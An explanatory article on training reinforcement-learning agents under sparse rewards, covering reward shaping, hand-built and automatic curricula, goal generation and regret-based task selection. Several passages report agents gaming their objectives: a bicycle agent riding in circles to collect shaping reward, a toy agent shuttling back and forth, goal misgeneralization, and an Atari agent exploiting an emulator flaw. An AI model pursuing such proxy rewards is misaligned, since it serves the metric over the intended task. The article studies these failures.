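# Curricula, goal relabeling and self-play as alternatives to reward shaping

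## Sparse rewards, reward shaping and what can be changed instead

Curricula, goal relabeling and self-play are methods for training a computer program on a task that gives no reward until the program completes it. They belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which decisions lead to reward. In many tasks, such as touching a marker with a robot arm or proving a theorem, success is easy to check but partial progress is hard to score. If only success is rewarded, a program that never succeeds by chance has nothing to learn from. The usual remedy, reward shaping, adds smaller rewards for partial progress, but the program may learn to collect these and neglect the task. Curricula, relabeling and self-play keep the original reward and change something else, such as where an attempt begins, which goal it counts towards, or who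 the opponent is.

### The basic terms

The learner in reinforcement learning is called the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At each step, the agent observes the environment's *state* and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* maps each state to an action or, more often, to probabilities of actions. An *episode*, or attempt, is one run from a starting state to an end.

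Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct choices in a row. The state is the number of correct choices so far, and the action is left or right. A wrong choice ends the episode, and the next one starts from the first choice. The reward is 1 for opening the lock and 0 otherwise.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

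G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

A discount factor below 1 favours quick solutions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. When episodes have a fixed maximum length, γ can be 1. The return of an attempt in the lock is then 1 or 0, and the average return equals the *success rate* p, the fraction of the current policy's attempts that succeed.

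A *value function* V(s) gives the agent's expected return from state s if it follows a given policy. A related function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected return.

Learning algorithms also differ in which experience they can learn from. *On-policy* methods learn from actions that the current policy chose, so their data become less useful as the policy changes. *Off-policy* methods can learn from actions that any policy chose, including an older version of the agent or a human demonstrator. Among common algorithms, Murphy lists REINFORCE and PPO as on-policy, and Q-learning, DDPG and soft actor-critic as off-policy. An off-policy learner can therefore store old failures and reuse them.

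### Why nothing happens before the first success

A *sparse reward* is constant except when the agent completes the task. In *Region Growing Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Molchanov, Hausman and colleagues (2018) call a binary signal of completion ideal for learning, because it comes naturally with many tasks and saves a great deal of engineering. One of their test tasks rewards a two-jointed arm only when its tip comes within 2 cm of the goal's centre at a speed below 0.2 metres per second. But random movement is very unlikely to produce the sequence of actions that earns such a reward.

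An agent that picks left or right at random in the lock has a 1/2 chance of being right at each of the 20 choices, so it opens the lock on average once in 2^20 attempts, or about 1.05 million. After 100,000 attempts, there is still a 91% chance that it has never opened it.

Those failures teach it nothing, and the reason lies in how the algorithms compute their updates. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE adjust the policy directly. They run a batch of attempts and shift the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. If every return in the batch is 0, every shift is 0. Subtracting the average return first, a common refinement, makes no difference, because the average is 0 as well. Q-learning goes by another route and ends in the same place. After each step it moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

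r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action in the new state s′. With all rewards at 0 and all estimates starting at 0, the target is always 0.

The gradient is not zero, but the agent has to estimate it from its attempts, and in any batch without a success the estimate is exactly zero. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per choice, which a logistic function turns into the probability of choosing correctly. The success rate p is the product of the 20 probabilities, and at the random starting point its slope with respect to each number is p/2, or 2^−21, about one in two million.

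If some early successes raise the probability of each correct choice from 0.5 to 0.6, the lock opens about once in 27,000 attempts instead of once in a million. So the agent spends most of its attempts reaching the first few successes.

The same problem is worse in continuous environments. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) consider an agent that gets a reward of 1 whenever it comes within a distance ε of a goal. In a noisy environment with n dimensions, the chance of landing that close to a given goal is proportional to ε^n, so in six dimensions, halving ε makes success 64 times rarer. In their experiments, a standard learner that took the goal as an input could no longer learn in six dimensions. They argue that better exploration alone won't fix this, because the space is too large for any agent to cover.

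### Reward shaping and the bicycle

Reward shaping adds a second reward F to the task's own reward R, and the agent trains on the sum. It often works, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits it with successes in environments as complex as the video game Dota 2. The same paper warns that adding F can change which policy is optimal, and that an agent may then do arbitrarily badly at the intended task.

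The classic failure involves a bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they paid the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. Part of each lap pointed at the goal and earned reward, the rest cost nothing, and there was always another lap. (Randløv's bicycle had a long afterlife: its trajectories supplied the cover design for the 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook.)

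Klassen's (2016) lecture on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the failure with a toy problem. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To hurry the agent along, a designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, for a total of 1, so an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

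Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds only the discounted difference in potential between the new state s′ and the old one:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With this *potential-based shaping*, the shaped and original rewards have the same optimal policies (in tasks without discounting, the end state must have potential 0). In the toy problem, a step back now takes away the 3 that the step forward earned, so shuttling loses 2 per round trip, as it did without the bonus. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other added reward may change which policies are optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

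That guarantee is strong, but it doesn't solve the problem of sparse rewards, because someone still has to supply Φ. Klassen points out that the optimal value function would make an excellent potential, but that is roughly what the agent is trying to learn. In the grid world he describes from the 1999 experiments, moves succeeded 80% of the time, so the designers could estimate the optimal value function as the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For many tasks, nobody has an estimate that good. The guarantee also covers only the optimum. Shaped and unshaped learners converge to the same policy, as *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes, but they behave differently while they learn, so shaping can affect the policy a training run produces if it stops early.

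The lock also shows that whether shaping helps can depend on the learning algorithm. Let Φ be the number of correct choices so far, falling to 0 when the attempt ends, and let γ be 1. Each correct choice before the last earns a shaping reward of 1, and a wrong choice after k correct ones earns −k, so the rewards over a failed attempt sum to 0. From the state with k correct choices, the remaining rewards of any failed attempt sum to −k, whether the agent's next choice is right or wrong. A policy-gradient learner that uses total returns therefore gets no more information than it would without shaping. Q-learning does benefit, because it scores an action by the immediate reward plus its current estimate for the next state. With all estimates at 0, it immediately scores a correct choice above a wrong one.

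A bonus of 1 for each correct choice, never taken back, would help both kinds of learner. It would also be safe in the lock, because the learner can't go round in a loop to collect the bonus repeatedly, as it could in the bicycle task. Whether an added reward does harm depends on the environment as much as on the reward, and designers often don't know the environment well enough to tell in advance.

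### What it means to keep the task

A *curriculum* is a changing distribution of training tasks, usually running from easier to harder. Molchanov and colleagues say its main advantage is that it leaves the reward alone, so the agent learns directly on the final objective. But the reward is only one part of what designers specify. A *task specification* consists of a success criterion and the situations in which designers want the agent to meet it. For the lock, the criterion is that it opens, and the situation is an agent standing at the first choice. Starting the agent at the twentieth choice changes the situation but not the criterion.

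*Specification fidelity* is how closely the behaviour that training favours matches the behaviour that the task specification favours. Keeping the reward unchanged is not enough to establish fidelity, which involves three separate questions.

1. Is the success criterion unchanged? Designers can usually answer this by reading the code that pays the reward. The bicycle agent's designers would have had to answer no, since they paid for progress as well as arrival.

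2. Is the best policy in training also best for the real task? Potential-based shaping shows that the answer can be yes even after the reward has changed. It can also be no when the reward hasn't changed. Imagine an agent that cannot see which of the 20 choices it faces, and that trains mostly on the last one. The best it can do in training is to favour whatever opens the last choice, and from the real starting point that may fail at once.

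3. Does the learned policy still pursue the goal in new situations? Suppose that in every training lock a green lamp happens to mark the correct side. An agent that has learned to go for green opens all of them, and it is as good as any policy could be by the standards of training. In a lock with the lamps swapped it heads confidently the wrong way. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*: capable pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training.

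### What each method changes and what it needs

Each alternative to changing the reward requires some other control over training, which the designer may not have. The method of Molchanov and colleagues, which expands outward from a known state and practises short trips before long ones, requires that the agent can start in any state. This takes one line of code in a simulator but is mostly impossible with a physical robot. The method also needs a function that maps any state to the goal it achieves, such as one that reads the position of a block on a table. *Hindsight relabeling*, which replays past experience as if a goal the agent actually reached had been the intended one, needs a similar function. Other methods need a *verifier* (a program or rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded) or an opponent of suitable strength.

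| Method | What it changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum over starting states | Where attempts begin | A simulator that can reset to chosen states |
| Curriculum over tasks | Which tasks the agent practises, and when | A supply of tasks of varying difficulty, and a success rate for each |
| Hindsight relabeling | The goal attached to recorded attempts | A map from states to goals, and usually an off-policy learner |
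| Subgoals | The time scale of decisions | A space of subgoals that a higher-level policy can set and check |
| Competitive self-play | The opponent | A game with a rule for who wins, and copies or earlier versions of the agent to play against |
| Task-setting self-play | Who sets the tasks | A second agent to propose tasks, and a verifier or a resettable environment to check them |

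## Building a staged curriculum by hand

An agent that guesses at random opens the 20-choice lock about once in a million attempts. If it practises the lock backwards, it needs about 40. Training starts at the last choice, where a guess is right half the time, so the agent needs 2 attempts on average. The start then moves back one choice. The agent already knows the later choices and only has to guess the new one, which again takes 2 attempts on average, for a total of 40 over the 20 stages.

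Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, tried this on the same problem under another name, the "blind cliff walk", where one action takes the agent a step along a cliff and the other sends it over the edge. When every attempt began at the real start, learning time grew exponentially with the length of the cliff. When the start moved backwards, it grew only quadratically. (A blog post on the same work, OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), gives the growth as linear. In the lock, the number of attempts does grow linearly, but attempts get longer as the start moves back, and the 40 attempts contain about 230 single choices.)

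The calculation favors the method because it assumes that the trainer can place the agent at any choice and that one success teaches the agent a choice permanently. A neural network learns more gradually and makes mistakes. At the twentieth stage, the agent must make one correct guess and repeat 19 learned choices. If it gets each learned choice right 95% of the time, it opens the lock in 19% of attempts. At 80%, it succeeds in only 0.7% of attempts.

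### The procedure

1. Choose what to stage. The usual candidates are the starting state, the distance between start and goal, the difficulty of the environment, and the share of the solution that the agent gets for free. The trainer has to be able to set it before each attempt, and at the easiest setting an untrained agent should succeed fairly often.

2. Set a promotion threshold, the success rate at which the next stage begins. Salimans and Chen used 20%, while Molchanov and colleagues counted a start as mastered only above 90%. A fixed threshold gets stricter by itself as the task grows. In the lock, a guessing agent passes a 20% threshold at the first stage, but at the twentieth it has to get each choice right about 92% of the time.

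3. Keep earlier stages in the mix. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, took 100 of every 300 starts from those the agent had practised before. Molchanov and colleagues took 65 of every 200.

4. Finish on the real task, and measure progress there from the beginning. Florensa and colleagues changed the training starts at every iteration but always scored the policy on the original ones.

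### Working outwards from the goal

Few tasks come with a list of states ordered by difficulty, so Florensa and colleagues generate one from a single state in which the task is already complete, such as a ring at the bottom of a peg. From there, a simulated robot takes 50 random actions, and every state it passes through becomes a candidate start. This keeps the candidates physically possible, whereas random changes to the joint angles could put the arm inside another object. The algorithm collects 10,000 candidates, keeps 200, adds 100 starts from earlier rounds and trains the policy for a few updates. It then discards starts where the agent succeeds less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, and begins new random walks from the rest.

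They tested this with a sparse reward on a seven-jointed arm that had to slide a ring down a tight-fitting peg or turn a key in a lock, starting from any feasible position within 40 cm. When the same learning algorithm trained evenly on all starts, it succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key. Even those successes came from starts where the task was already mostly done. In the ring task, 14% of the test starts already had the ring on the peg. The policies trained on a growing set of starts learned to reach the goal from far away. A simpler version, which expanded outwards from every start regardless of its success rate, also beat training evenly on all starts but learned more slowly than the full method.

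Florensa and colleagues also tried shaping, by adding a penalty for distance from the goal. It made little difference on the ring task and made performance on the key task considerably worse, because for distant starts the penalty pulled the policy towards a poor solution. Changing the starts worked better here than changing the reward, though it depends on resets that shaping doesn't need.

Sometimes one extra starting state is enough. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues wanted a simulated arm to pick up a box and move it to a target in the air. They couldn't train any policy for this until they recorded one state in which the gripper already held the box and began half the training episodes from it. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) used the same technique.

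Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they didn't need the grasped start if the target was sometimes in the air and sometimes on the table, so *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) dropped it. *MaMiC* (2019) also ruled out grasped starts, and one of its set-ups put the target on the table half the time. This probably works because the arm can push a box to a target on the table, which gives it some early successes to learn from. Varying the target is also easier than resetting a robot with a box in its grip. Andrychowicz and colleagues also used hindsight relabeling, so their finding doesn't show that varied targets would be enough on their own.

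### Montezuma's Revenge from the end

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys and treasure in a series of rooms full of traps. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen recorded a single demonstration that scored 71,500 in about 15 minutes, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. They first trained the agent from a point near the end of the recording, and moved the starting point earlier whenever at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score from that point on. The reward was always the game's own score, so the agent didn't have to copy the demonstration.

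After two weeks on 128 graphics processors, the agent scored 74,500. The best earlier result that Salimans and Chen list is 41,098. The agent picked up diamonds that the demonstrator had missed and used a key that reappeared after enough time. Salimans and Chen describe the reappearing key as a feature of the game they hadn't known about, but according to the documentation of *atari reset*, the project's code, the agent had learned to exploit a flaw in the emulator, the program that imitates the old console. Because the reward was unchanged, the agent was still learning to increase the score in the emulator. That was the intended task if the designers meant the emulated game, but not if they meant the original.

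Because the game is deterministic, the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result, and an agent can get far by learning one route very precisely. To see how much the agent depended on this, Salimans and Chen repeated its last action with a probability of 25% at every frame, a standard test known as sticky actions. The average score fell to 10,000. When the agent instead took a random action 1% of the time, the average fell to 8,400. Most attempts still reached the demonstrator's score after a random pause of up to 30 steps at the start, so the agent wasn't just replaying a fixed sequence of button presses. Human players also do worse under these disturbances, but anecdotally their scores drop less.

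If the task specification includes noise, training should too. Irpan (2018) made this point about Go-Explore, a later system that used the same backward method, and expected that retraining with sticky actions would easily address it. Irpan was more concerned about the method's need to reset to arbitrary states, which retraining would not remove.

### Staging the environment

*Domain randomization* trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, with different friction, gravity, delays and so on, in the hope that it will cope with the real world. Somebody has to decide how widely each property should vary. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) used a curriculum to set these ranges. Training starts in a single environment based on measurements of the real robot. From time to time, the system sets one property to the edge of its current range and counts how many goals the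 agent reaches in a row. If the average count exceeds an upper threshold, that edge moves outwards by a fixed step, and if the average falls below a lower threshold, the edge moves back in.

The reward here was dense. The agent earned reward for reducing the distance to the current goal, plus 5 for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping the cube. The project therefore gives no evidence on whether a curriculum can replace shaping, but it did include a good test of whether the schedule matters. On a simpler task, turning a block in the hand, the researchers compared growing ranges with ranges fixed at four of the widths that an earlier automatic run had reached. All the policies trained from scratch for the same length of time. The policy with growing ranges reached high scores in simulation much sooner than the rest, and the wider the fixed ranges, the longer training took.

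On the physical robot, a policy trained with hand-tuned ranges turned the block correctly an average of 2.7 times in a row, compared with 42.5 in simulation. A policy trained for equally long with growing ranges averaged 13.3 on the robot. On the Rubik's cube, policies trained for equally long averaged 1.8 successful moves with hand-tuned ranges and 3.8 with growing ranges. The headline results came from a policy trained for months on a larger scale, which averaged 26.8 moves and completed a full scramble, a task as hard as solving the cube, in 2 of 10 trials. Because that policy had more computing as well as wider ranges, the two equal-time comparisons are better evidence for the method, though each used only 10 trials per policy.

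Training never included the real robot, so this curriculum could not strictly end on the real task. Instead, it widened the range of simulated conditions to try to cover the real ones.

### Starting a language model partway through a solution

When developers train a language model on maths problems by reinforcement learning, they commonly reward it only if a verifier accepts the final answer. The model writes its answer piece by piece, and a long derivation resembles the lock because one wrong step usually spoils the answer. A written solution serves as the demonstration. The trainer reveals most of it, has the model finish it, and reveals less as the model improves.

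*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) does this separately for each problem. The training program picks the share of the solution to reveal at random from a range, which initially runs from none to all of it. The model then makes several attempts. If their average reward is below a threshold, the share just used becomes the new minimum, so the model gets at least as much help next time. Otherwise, that share becomes the new maximum and the minimum drops to zero. Hard problems therefore keep their hints longer than easy ones.

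Amani and colleagues tested the method on a task where ordinary training should fail. They gave a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, a string of 16 bits and asked for 16 pairs of bits. The first bit of each pair could be either value, and the second had to record whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. A random answer in the right format has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for an incorrect one with the right number of bits. After a model learned the format from 1,024 examples, its reward stayed at 0.1 under ordinary reinforcement learning. With shrinking hints, the model learned the task in under 700 iterations.

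They report gains over standard reinforcement learning on ordinary maths problems, but no benefit for models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions or trained on most of the problem types. Such models probably solve enough problems without hints that they don't need a million attempts to get a first success.

Several systems from 2026 use simpler schedules. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) removes one step of a puzzle solution per stage until the model starts from the bare puzzle. *IRIS* (2026) turns each n-step maths solution into n−1 exercises, which range from finishing a nearly complete solution to writing all of it. *RPO* (2026) trains models to complete partly written, correct reasoning and claims up to 92.6% faster training. Some of that speedup presumably comes from generating less text in each attempt.

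### How much the order matters

Trainers who have no solutions to reveal can still sort the problems from easy to hard. In the most careful test of this, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found that neither easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy nor mixed schedules consistently beat random order. They generated arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly, by the number of inference steps, quantities or characters. They trained six models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on the easier levels, with the same number of updates for every schedule, and tested them on harder ones. The result held for both reinforcement learning and supervised training on worked solutions.

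Ordering the problems from easy to hard made almost no difference to the final scores. On word problems with 11 or more steps, Llama 3.2 1B got 3% right before training, 27% after reinforcement learning in random order and 28% after the same training in easy-to-hard order. Mordig and colleagues note that the result may not hold for larger models, messier problems or other training budgets, and that a curriculum might speed up learning without changing the final score.

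Order matters much more in the lock than it does here, but even in the lock, most of the gain comes from having easy cases at all, and the rest comes from their order. Suppose each attempt at the lock begins at one of the 20 choices, picked at random. The last choice comes up once in 20 attempts, and a guess there is right half the time, so the agent needs about 40 attempts to learn it. Every earlier choice then takes at most another 40 or so, which makes about 800 in all. That is 20 times slower than going strictly backwards, but still about 1,300 times faster than always starting at the beginning.

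Mordig and colleagues' random-order runs included easy cases from the first batch. On one type of word problem, Llama 3.2 1B initially solved 59% of the easier training problems but only 4% of the hardest, and it ended at 94% on the hardest under either schedule. In Amani and colleagues' bit-string experiment, by contrast, an earlier method called R3, which trains evenly on all cut-off points of a solution, learned much more slowly than their adaptive method. R3 had reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations, over 20 times as many as the adaptive method needed.

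An even mix isn't always enough, as the ring and the key showed. Florensa and colleagues studied a similar failure in a maze, where most starts gave no reward and the few successes in an early batch could all come from one side of the goal. The policy then learned to head in that direction from everywhere. A strict order is therefore most justified when easy cases are a small share of the mix, or when what the agent learns from a few of them misleads it about the others.

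Some results do favour sorting. *mR3* (2025) trained models to judge other models' answers and got its best validation score from easy-to-hard order, ahead of random and reversed order. It measured difficulty by how often another model answered correctly, so its scale is less exact than the one Mordig and colleagues used.

Curricula have also been tested in pretraining, the first phase of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. The model gets feedback on every word, so reward isn't sparse and the results are only loosely relevant to the lock. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and finds that sorting the text mainly made training more stable for smaller models. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separated the effect of order from the effect of selection by shuffling the same texts that a successful curriculum had used. The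 shuffled version beat the fully random baseline, and the sorted version beat both.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) shows why that separation is necessary. Its curriculum cut the prediction error on code from 1.99 to 0.81 bits per byte, but did slightly worse on general knowledge. The curriculum sorted only ordinary prose and left the code shuffled, so the gain on code can't come from putting easy code first. It also removed garbled documents first, while the random baseline kept them.

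### Failures and their symptoms

The easiest failure to spot is a stall, where the success rate at one stage levels off below the threshold and the start stops moving. The step between stages may be too large, or the agent may act too randomly to string together everything it has learned, or too predictably to try the alternative it needs. Salimans and Chen had to tune this balance between randomness and predictability carefully for Montezuma's Revenge, and they found no settings that got through the whole curriculum for two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall. OpenAI acknowledged that some runs failed to converge even on Montezuma's Revenge.

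The documentation of *atari reset* recommends lowering the learning rate and the amount of randomness when progress stops. Molchanov and colleagues instead adjust how far their random walks spread, increasing the distance when the average success rate is above 70% and reducing it when the rate is below. Such tuning is one reason Salt and Gallagher (2025), in *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call hand-made curricula tedious and subjective, and one reason many researchers now let an algorithm choose the next task.

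Forgetting is harder to see, because the success rate at the current stage can rise while the agent loses an earlier skill. The lock partly protects against this, since every successful attempt from further back passes through all the later choices. But when starts spread out from the goal in many directions, the agent can improve in one direction while getting worse in another. The remedy is to keep both training and testing on old starts.

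Agents can also carry habits from the easy stages into the real task. A model that always receives the first half of a solution gets no practice in beginning one, so Amani and colleagues withhold the whole solution in a small random share of attempts. The symptom is a gap between the success rates with and without help, and an average can hide it. When half the episodes begin with the box in the gripper, an overall success rate of 50% could mean that the arm always succeeds from there and never picks up a box from the table. (An easy stage can also change which policy is best, and then more training won't remove the habit.)

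The last problem is that the agent could never reach some starts by itself, and others can't be reached by working backwards from the goal. Florensa and colleagues assume that random actions can lead from the goal to every start of interest and back again. If the task includes an irreversible step, such as gluing two parts together, random actions won't undo it, so the set of starts stops growing even though the agent succeeds from every start in it.

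Demonstrations get past irreversible steps, but the agent may not be able to reproduce the recorded states. Salimans and Chen's agent acted at a different frame rate from the demonstrator and with some randomness, so when it started earlier in the recording, it usually reached states that were only similar to the later recorded ones. It coped with this in Montezuma's Revenge but did much less well in Gravitar and Pitfall. An agent with this problem succeeds from the recorded states but fails when it reaches similar states on its own.

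A language model can run into the same difficulty when somebody else wrote the first half of the solution. *Re²* (2026) avoids this by cutting off the model's own answers at a random point, up to 80% of the way through, and having the model continue from there. It aims to teach the model when to give up on a line of reasoning and start again, so some of these beginnings are bad, but the model wrote all of them itself.

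## Letting an algorithm choose the next task

A hand-built curriculum needs someone to rank the tasks and decide when to move on. An algorithm can do both by repeatedly proposing candidate tasks, scoring each one from the agent's recent attempts, and training the agent on those with the best scores. It then scores the tasks again, because training has changed the agent.

Suppose the candidate tasks in the lock are its 20 possible starting points, and the agent has mastered the last five choices but guesses at the rest. It always succeeds with five or fewer choices left, half the time with six, a quarter of the time with seven, and an eighth of the time with eight. An algorithm that picks tasks the agent solves about half the time chooses the start with six choices left, then moves on to seven once the agent has learned the new choice, and so works backwards through the lock without anyone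 specifying that order.

### Four scores

With the simplest score, the algorithm accepts a task if the agent's success rate p is within a set range, such as 10% to 90%. *Learning progress* is the recent change in the success rate, so it favours tasks on which the agent is improving (or, in some versions, getting worse). *Regret* is the gap between the best achievable return on a task and the return the agent gets. The *learnability score* is p(1 − p), which is highest for tasks the agent solves half the time.

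Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, explain the learnability score as a product. The first factor, p, is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much it still has to gain. The product is also the variance of a pass/fail reward. If the reward R is always 1 or 0, then R² = R, so the average of R² is p, just like the average of R. The variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average:

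Var(R) = p − p² = p(1 − p)

So the score measures how inconsistent the agent's results are. The table shows the score for five tasks. The last column gives the chance that 8 attempts include at least one success and one failure, which is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Failure rate 1 − p | Chance of mixed results in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
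| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a perfect policy would always succeed at a task, regret equals the failure rate. But if the agent's success rate is 0, the task may be possible, with a regret of 1, or impossible, with a regret of 0. Learnability is 0 in both cases, so choosing tasks by learnability avoids impossible ones but also ignores possible ones that the agent has never solved. It therefore can't produce a first success by itself. If the agent fails every candidate task, they all score 0, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

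### Generating goals of the right difficulty

In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Florensa, Held and colleagues trained a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes a goal as input along with the current state. Their method, Goal GAN, uses a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks called a generator and a discriminator. The generator produces goals, such as positions for a robot to reach, and the discriminator judges them.

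1. Run the untrained policy and teach the generator to propose places that the agent happened to reach. The agent can probably reach these again.

2. Take 200 goals from the generator and 100 from a store of earlier ones. Train the policy on them with a sparse reward.

3. Label each goal by whether the policy reached it in 10% to 90% of attempts.

4. Train the discriminator to recognise goals within that band and the generator to produce goals that the discriminator accepts. Then go back to step 2.

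The exact limits hardly mattered: any lower limit below 25% and upper limit above 75% gave basically the same result.

The main test used a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach any chosen point in an open square or a U-shaped maze. Goal GAN learned faster than training on evenly spread goals, many of which the robot couldn't reach. It also beat SAGG-RIAC, an older method that divides the space of goals into regions and favours those with the most learning progress. SAGG-RIAC explored more slowly because it increasingly favoured areas it had already divided finely. Only about 20% of Goal GAN's training goals were in the intended band, but it performed nearly as well as a version that needed far more testing because it tried out candidate goals and kept only those in the band. A variant that didn't use the difficulty labels did worse.

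Florensa and colleagues also tried replacing the sparse reward with a penalty for distance from the goal, and the four-legged robot learned to stand still. The same penalty worked perfectly in another experiment, where a point moved through an open strip and the best route was a straight line.

Salt and Gallagher criticise Goal GAN because it depends on carefully chosen initial goals and its training is unstable. Another difficulty arises when most of the goals the generator can express are impossible. Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) studied such a case in *Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions*, using a simulated room full of coloured objects. Each goal was a colour or pair of colours that the agent had to bring to the centre of its view. To find green, the agent might have to carry a yellow object to a blue one and look between them.

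Their method has a *proposer* (the "setter" of the title), which sets goals, and a *solver*, which attempts them. A third network, the judge, learns to predict the solver's chance of success from the results of past attempts. Three terms train the proposer:

- Validity makes the proposer more likely to generate goals that the solver has achieved, whether or not it was trying to.

- Feasibility controls difficulty. The algorithm draws a target success rate f evenly between 0 and 1 and passes it to the proposer, which generates a goal g. The penalty is (J(g) − log(f/(1 − f)))², where J(g) is the judge's prediction expressed as log-odds.

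- Coverage favours variety, so that the proposer doesn't settle on a handful of goals.

The solver needed all three terms to do well on pairs of colours, but various subsets were enough for single colours. In a grid world where the agent combined objects to make new ones, validity and coverage were necessary, while feasibility only made the results more consistent. Each condition had three runs. Goal GAN matched the method on a simple location-finding task but did worse on colours, where it drifted towards goals that were too easy. Racanière and colleagues suggest that its discriminator used most of its capacity to determine which goals were possible, leaving little for distinguishing easy goals from hard ones.

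They also point out that a difficult task can be irrelevant. Flips could be challenging and novel for a self-driving car, for example, but nobody needs it to do them. So they added an optional term that steers the proposer towards goals the designers care about. When those goals were pairs drawn from 12 bright colours, a solver that trained only on them learned nothing. With the untargeted curriculum, the solver eventually learned to reach them, and with the targeted one it learned much sooner. None of the four scores measures which tasks matter, so the designers have to supply that information, either with a term like this or by limiting the candidates.

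### Estimating regret

Computing regret requires the return of the best possible policy, which is usually unknown. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate regret by training a second agent. In their method, PAIRED, designers specify what can vary, such as the position of the walls in a maze, and another learned policy, the adversary, chooses the details. If the adversary were rewarded only for making the agent fail, it could wall off the goal. PAIRED avoids this as follows.

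1. The adversary builds a maze.

2. The protagonist, which is the agent the designers want to train, and a second agent, the antagonist, each attempt the maze several times.

3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.

4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

In an impossible maze, both agents get 0, so the adversary earns nothing. To keep earning, it has to build mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet. (In theory, if all three reach an equilibrium, the protagonist's worst-case regret is as low as possible.)

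The estimate's accuracy depends on the antagonist's skill. If both agents fail a difficult but possible maze, the maze scores 0, just like an impossible one. The adversary can also exploit accidental differences between the two agents. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) reports that in a car-racing game, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

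*Prioritized level replay* needs neither a second agent nor a learned adversary. It assumes a random generator that can recreate any level of a game from its seed number. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, score a level by how badly the agent's value function predicted what happened there. At each step, the prediction error is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

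and the level's score is the average size of the accumulated errors over an attempt of T steps:

S = (1/T) Σ_t |Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k|

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later errors count. Errors are largest on levels where the agent sometimes succeeds. They are small on levels far beyond its ability, where it correctly predicts no reward, and on levels it has mastered, where it correctly predicts success.

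Before each attempt, the algorithm either draws a new level or replays an old one. When it replays, it picks by score with probability 1 − ρ, and otherwise favours levels it hasn't tried for a while, since their scores are out of date. When it picks by score, it gives each level a weight of (1/rank)^{1/β}. In Jiang's maze experiments, ρ was 0.3 and β was 0.1, so the second-ranked level had 1/1,024 of the weight of the first. Picking by score therefore almost always chose the top level, and most of the variety came from favouring levels that hadn't been tried recently.

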